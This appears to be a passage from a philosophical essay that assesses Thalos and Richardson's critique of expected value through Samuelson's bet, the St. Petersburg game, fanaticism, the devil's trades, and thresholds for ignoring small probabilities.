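Thalos objects that this gives the colleague the option of stopping after any toss, when he may have meant to commit himself to all 100. Samuelson did consider such a commitment in a footnote, though Thalos says he never did. There the bettor is held to the full contract and learns the result only at the end. The option to stop doesn't weaken the proof either. It can't make someone who maximizes expected utility worse off, since he doesn't have to use it, so a series that isn't worth starting with the option isn't worth starting without it.

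Stefánsson restates the argument for committed packages and shows that it needs a principle called event-wise dominance, which is a better premise to challenge. Roughly, the principle says that if you would prefer not to add another bet however the first 99 turn out, you should prefer 99 bets to 100. People who care about the overall spread of outcomes can reasonably reject this, even though it sounds obvious. In Stefánsson's example, one of 100 tickets is drawn. Option A pays $3,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and option B pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. Someone who knew that the ticket was among the first 34 might choose B for the certain $2,400. On any other ticket, both options pay nothing. Yet before the draw she might prefer A, because she will probably get nothing either way and A adds little to that risk.

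Samuelson allowed in another footnote that the colleague's attitude might change with his wealth, but Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, found that this doesn't reconcile his two answers under the utility functions economists normally use. These functions have a single number for risk aversion, which is 1 for the logarithm. With $10,001, the colleague would need a number above 48 to refuse one bet and below 8.5 to accept a hundred. Whelan concludes that the refusal is the odder answer and attributes it to loss aversion, a tendency to feel losses more keenly than gains.

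Thalos also overlooks a difference between the colleague's case and Left and Right. The gambler with $500 stakes the same total whether she plays ten times or a thousand, but the colleague asks to risk up to $10,000 instead of $100. Samuelson told him he should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2. He can't lose more than $100 on that series, and his chance of losing anything is 1 in 2,300. Expected utility theory supports dividing a stake this way, and this is the only benefit of small stakes in Thalos and Richardson's example.

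### One choice among many

Thalos claims more broadly that decisions form a network. The value of a car tyre depends on how many others you have, and skipping a night of toothbrushing matters because of its effect on later nights. She argues that utility theories evaluate each decision by itself and don't address how to bundle decisions or when to reconsider a plan. These theories can handle the tyre, because an outcome can include everything the person owns. Plans are more difficult, but there are theories about them.

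Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, applies two of them to the colleague, supposing he faces the bet once a day for 100 days. She gives him the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility theory, which allows his original answers. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted here by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. One bet is then worth −$100 + $300 × (1/2)², or −$25, while a package of 100 is worth about $4,005. If he is resolute (he chooses the best plan and keeps to it), he will accept every day. If he is sophisticated (he predicts his later choices and works backwards), he will refuse every day, though he would pay up to about $4,005 at the start to bind himself to accept.

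Thoma then points out that everyone faces a long series of risky choices over a lifetime. A resolute person who takes this into account should accept even the single bet, since it is one of many. This is a problem for Thalos, because if decisions belong to a lifelong network, the colleague was wrong to judge one bet in isolation, and it is his refusal that needs defending. Wilkinson shows that the argument has exceptions, including very high stakes and options with equal expected values. So even in a long series, a cautious person will prefer Right to Left at the same price, though at small stakes the difference may be worth only cents.

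Thalos considers extending the standard theory over time by treating a person as a succession of short-lived selves playing a game with each other. She rejects this approach because each self would still decide in isolation, and she leaves it to her opponents to explain the colleague's answers in those terms. They do need to explain his answers somehow. If they appeal to loss aversion, they have to say whether it is a mistake or a legitimate part of what he cares about. Calling it legitimate means giving up the usual assumption that only final wealth matters.

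Thalos needs a rule for ranking gambles as instruments. With ten plays at $50, Right offers a better chance of doubling the money and no risk of loss, while Left offers a far better chance of tripling it. She doubts that any purely formal theory can weigh such considerations against each other. Until she offers a way to weigh them, her claim that Left is the worse instrument holds only for particular goals, and for those goals expected utility theory already gives the same answer.

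## Does the argument help against fanaticism about expected value?

Fanaticism, in decision theory, is the view that for any sure good, some tiny chance of a large enough good is better. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) gives the example of a donor choosing between an anti-malaria charity and a research project. The charity would certainly save 1,000 lives. The project has a 1 in 10^18 chance (one in a billion billion) of bringing about a future with 10^27 happy lives, and will otherwise achieve nothing. Its expected value is 10^27 × 10^−18, or a billion lives, so a donor who maximizes expected value funds the research. If the chance were a million times smaller, a prize a million times larger would keep the expected value the same.

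Thalos and Richardson don't discuss fanaticism under that name. They warn that their principles may not suit other gambles, and that "Readers may generalize at their own risk." Any use of their argument against fanaticism is therefore an inference from their premises. The inference is natural to try because they attack the expectation principle, which implies that the donor should fund the research. Thalos built on the article in her 2017 paper, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the paradox did not list the article as of April 2025.

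### The devil's trades

A series of reasonable-looking steps leads to fanaticism, absurd as it sounds. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, you have less than one chance in 10^21 of getting 10^50,000 years, and you die shortly afterwards. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, points out that if you had stopped after ten trades, you would have had a better than 99% chance of ten billion years.

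Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how to value gambles has one of three unpleasant consequences. It can be reckless (their word for fanatical) and rank the last ticket above the first. It can be timid, so that at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a slight fall in its probability. Or it can violate transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. You could then prefer each ticket to the one before without preferring the last to the first.

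### Small probabilities and few plays

Some philosophers avoid fanaticism by ignoring very small probabilities. In 1777 Buffon proposed ignoring anything less likely than 1 in 10,000, which was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Nicholas Smith defends a modern version, in which every gamble has some probability threshold below which a rational person may ignore outcomes. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, says we should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake, because people who maximize expected utility can be very likely to end up poor and "on death's door".

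Thalos and Richardson say that a small probability is no reason by itself to discount an outcome. In their view, whether to discount it depends on Thalos's faithfulness condition, which in turn depends on how often the person can play. A 1 in 1,024 chance of winning $1,024 hardly matters to a customer who plays twice, but it matters to a seller of a million plays, who will pay that prize about a thousand times.

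The two approaches also give the St. Petersburg game very different values. Buffon's threshold leaves the first 13 lines of the payout table, so the game is worth about $13. Barrett reports that Monton suggests a threshold of 1 in two quadrillion, which leaves 50 lines and a value of about $50. (Barrett says 46, but the fiftieth line still has a probability of about 1 in 1.1 quadrillion.) To bring the value down to the $4 or so that people bid, a player would have to ignore every win of $32 or more. Nobody would call the 1 in 16 chance of such a win negligible, so the low bids need some other justification, such as the small number of plays.

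Yoaav Isaacs objected that Smith's rule, combined with another principle that Smith accepts, will sometimes lead a person to take an arbitrarily large risk for an arbitrarily small reward. Ignoring small risks that recur is also clearly dangerous, since half a million independent one-in-a-million risks give a 39% chance of at least one accident. Smith answers this by letting the threshold vary from case to case. Thalos and Richardson have less trouble with it because their criterion already takes the number of repetitions into account.

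### Paying for each chance

Their argument is strongest when a player has to pay for each chance to win. Suppose a ticket costs $1,000 and has a 1 in 10^18 chance of paying $10^27. Its expected value is $1 billion. A player would need about 7 × 10^17 tickets for an even chance of winning at least once. Those tickets would cost about $7 × 10^20, millions of times the yearly output of the world economy. If she spends $1 million on tickets, her chance of winning is 1 in 10^15.

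Capital is a much tighter limit for the long-shot ticket than for the St. Petersburg game. In the St. Petersburg game, frequent small wins pay for most of the later plays, which is why $2,000 was ample at $8 a play. The long-shot ticket has no small wins, so the player must fund the whole series herself. The argument from capital therefore works better against this gamble than against the one Thalos and Richardson wrote about.

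A fanatic can still reply that a single ticket is worth far more than $1,000, even to someone who can't afford a long series of them. Whether her limited capital should lower the value of that one ticket depends on whether it is wrong to use expected values for a single play.

### Choosing once, for free

Barrett's donor already has the money, and the devil asks only for the ticket he is replacing. Neither choice involves debt, so the only part of the argument left is the appeal to playing once.

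*On expected utility, part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends choosing an option that you can predict will fail. It grants that having acted reasonably is little comfort after a loss, but argues that sometimes "what happens if you win is worth it", as with a career spent trying to prevent a 1% risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. This seems right for moderately small chances. Someone who judged each choice by its most likely result would save 1,000 lives for certain rather than take a 49% chance of saving 10^27. Thalos and Richardson don't recommend that rule, but they need some account of when a single chance is good enough to take.

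The devil's trades make this need more pressing, because the argument doesn't involve repeated play. Thalos and Richardson give no reason to reject transitivity, so to avoid the last ticket they would have to refuse a trade somewhere. A person who goes by the most likely result would accept 692 trades and refuse the 693rd, because it would lower her chance of survival from 50.04% to 49.99%. Refusing it however large the prize is timidity, and the point at which she refuses looks arbitrary.

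Barrett thinks opponents of fanaticism can accept this, because the boundary between negligible and non-negligible probabilities is vague. No single grain makes the difference between a heap and a non-heap, but it doesn't follow that one grain is a heap. Similarly, each of the devil's trades can look harmless even though the last ticket is bad. Thalos and Richardson could give the same answer, since the faithfulness condition is also a matter of degree.

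But the number of times a person can expect to see an outcome is its probability multiplied by the number of plays, which for a single play is just the probability. So in a one-off free choice, Thalos and Richardson's criterion is hard to distinguish from ignoring small probabilities, and it faces the same objections.

Barrett discusses one objection involving lives the chooser can't affect. Suppose the chooser can either save one life for certain or take a 1 in 5 chance of saving 1,000. (The probability is unrealistically large to keep the table small.) The random event that decides the gamble also determines how many people live on a distant planet.

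| | Chance 1/5 | Chance 1/5 | Chance 1/5 | Chance 1/5 | Chance 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives on the distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total if she saves one for certain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total if she takes the long shot | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both options are equally likely to bring a total of at least 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and only the long shot can bring more. Anyone who cares about the total should therefore take the long shot. If the distant planet is irrelevant to her choice, she should also take the long shot when the planet is empty. The same construction works for any probability.

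Barrett replies that the two principles behind this objection already conflict when the gambles are St. Petersburg games. The first is to prefer the better distribution of totals, and the second is to disregard what you can't affect. Fanatics can't rely on both without restricting at least one of them. Thalos, who thinks decisions form a network, might be willing to drop the second, in which case the donor's choice could depend on what is happening in another galaxy.

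Fanatics have trouble with the St. Petersburg game too. Kosonen describes a fanatic who holds a version that yields 2^n + 1 happy lives. However many lives she wins, she will pay $100 to swap them for a new St. Petersburg game, because she values the game above any finite number of lives. Foreseeing this, she pays $50 in advance to rule out the swap, although she could have kept the first game for nothing by refusing every offer. Barrett admits that people who ignore small probabilities can also pay for something they could have had for free.

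Kosonen (2025) calls the debate inconclusive. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) defends the intermediate view that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. Such a view could be enough for Thalos and Richardson, who need to show only that a player may reasonably decline. It would not show that someone who accepts a long shot is making a mistake.

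### When the prizes are lives

Thalos and Richardson allow a gambler's capital to be money "or what-have-you". This broad notion of capital is hard to apply when the prizes are units of utility, as in the modern version of the game, because nobody can borrow or hand over utility itself. A gambler stakes particular things that have utility for her, so we have to ask what those things are and whether she can continue after losing them.

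Thalos and Richardson's own example is a gamble with one's children's lives. A parent who loses once can't gamble again to come out ahead. Thalos and Richardson think such gambles are so unattractive at least partly because they can by their nature be taken only once. That can't be a large part of the explanation. Someone with one concert ticket can also bet it only once, and there is nothing terrible about that. Having ten children would give a parent more chances to play, but it wouldn't make playing any more reasonable. The gamble is terrible mainly because of what the parent would lose, which expected utility theory can take into account.

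The example does apply to one kind of fanatical gamble, in which humanity's survival is staked on a tiny chance of a much better future, because a loss ends all later play. But the problem with such a gamble can't be that the gambler is able to play too few times, since playing more rounds makes extinction more likely. Even if humanity has a 99% chance of surviving each round, it has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds.

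Barrett's donor, by contrast, can give again next year if the research fails, although 1,000 people whom the charity would have saved will have died. The capital here is the charitable budget, which limits the number of attempts just as money limits the number of tickets.

### A lifetime of different choices

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao defends maximizing expected value without assuming that any particular gamble recurs. He relies instead on the point, also made by Thoma, that each risky choice is one of many in a lifetime. In a long series of independent choices, each between a risky option and a safer one with a lower expected value, the average total advantage of always taking the riskier option grows in proportion to the number of choices. In the simplest case, where the choices are identical, the spread of the total grows only with the square root of that number.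 Zhao concludes that all but extraordinarily risk-averse people would prefer the policy of maximizing expected value, and that they should follow it in each choice.

In one of Zhao's examples, a health official can save 400 people for certain or take a 50% chance of saving all 1,000. Zhao puts the chance that the risky policy does worse over 100 such choices at 2.8%, but this includes ties, and the chance of saving strictly fewer people is 1.8%. For choices like these, Zhao has a good answer to the argument that it is reasonable to play safe when a gamble comes up only once. An official who plays safe because this outbreak won't recur is overlooking the other risky decisions that she and her colleagues will make.

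But the argument doesn't extend to fanatical choices. Zhao requires the series to be "well-behaved", which excludes cases where the stakes of one decision swamp the rest, and he accepts that a person may have no obligation to maximize expected value in such cases. The research project has a standard deviation of about 10^18 lives, a billion times its expected value. It would take about 10^18 similar choices for the standard deviation of the average outcome to fall to the size of the expected value. If each of eight billion people made 100 such choices, the chance that even one succeeded would be less than one in a million.

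Heavy tails cause a similar problem. Zhao imagines a philanthropist who offers either to inoculate ten children or to play a St. Petersburg game whose prizes start at one inoculated child. Even with prizes capped at about eight million children, the gamble has an expected value of 12.5 children, but 15 times out of 16 it helps fewer than ten. By the median formula that Paladini tested, an agency would have to take the unlimited gamble about 180,000 times to have an even chance of averaging more than ten children per gamble.

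So a long enough series can still favour the gamble when the gains have a heavy tail, though it may have to be far longer than a lifetime. This supports Thalos and Richardson against anyone who justifies fanatical choices by appealing to the long run, but it doesn't answer a fanatic who relies on the devil's trades.

### Contagion

The St. Petersburg game also causes trouble for people who never expect to play it. Hájek and Smithson, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, call the paradox contagious. Just as the game keeps its infinite expected value when the seller will probably break his promise, any option that carries any chance of playing it, however small, has infinite expected value.

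They use the Pasadena game to illustrate the problem, in a choice between pizza and Chinese food, but the St. Petersburg game has a similar effect. Suppose that either dinner might lead to a meeting with someone who sincerely offers the game. Then both dinners have infinite expected value, so the expectation principle can't rank them, even if the pizza is burnt. If only the pizza dinner might lead to such a meeting, the principle recommends the burnt pizza.

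Thalos and Richardson can resist this conclusion. If the chance of an offer is one in a billion per dinner, someone who eats out every night for 60 years has about a 1 in 46,000 chance of ever receiving one. Even if she did, a single play would probably win her $2 or $4. By their reasoning, an outcome she is so unlikely to meet needn't affect where she eats. Ignoring small probabilities or putting a ceiling on utility gives the same result. Those two proposals at least suggest how to compare the dinners once the game is set aside, whereas Thalos and Richardson reject the expectation principle as a general rule without replacing it.
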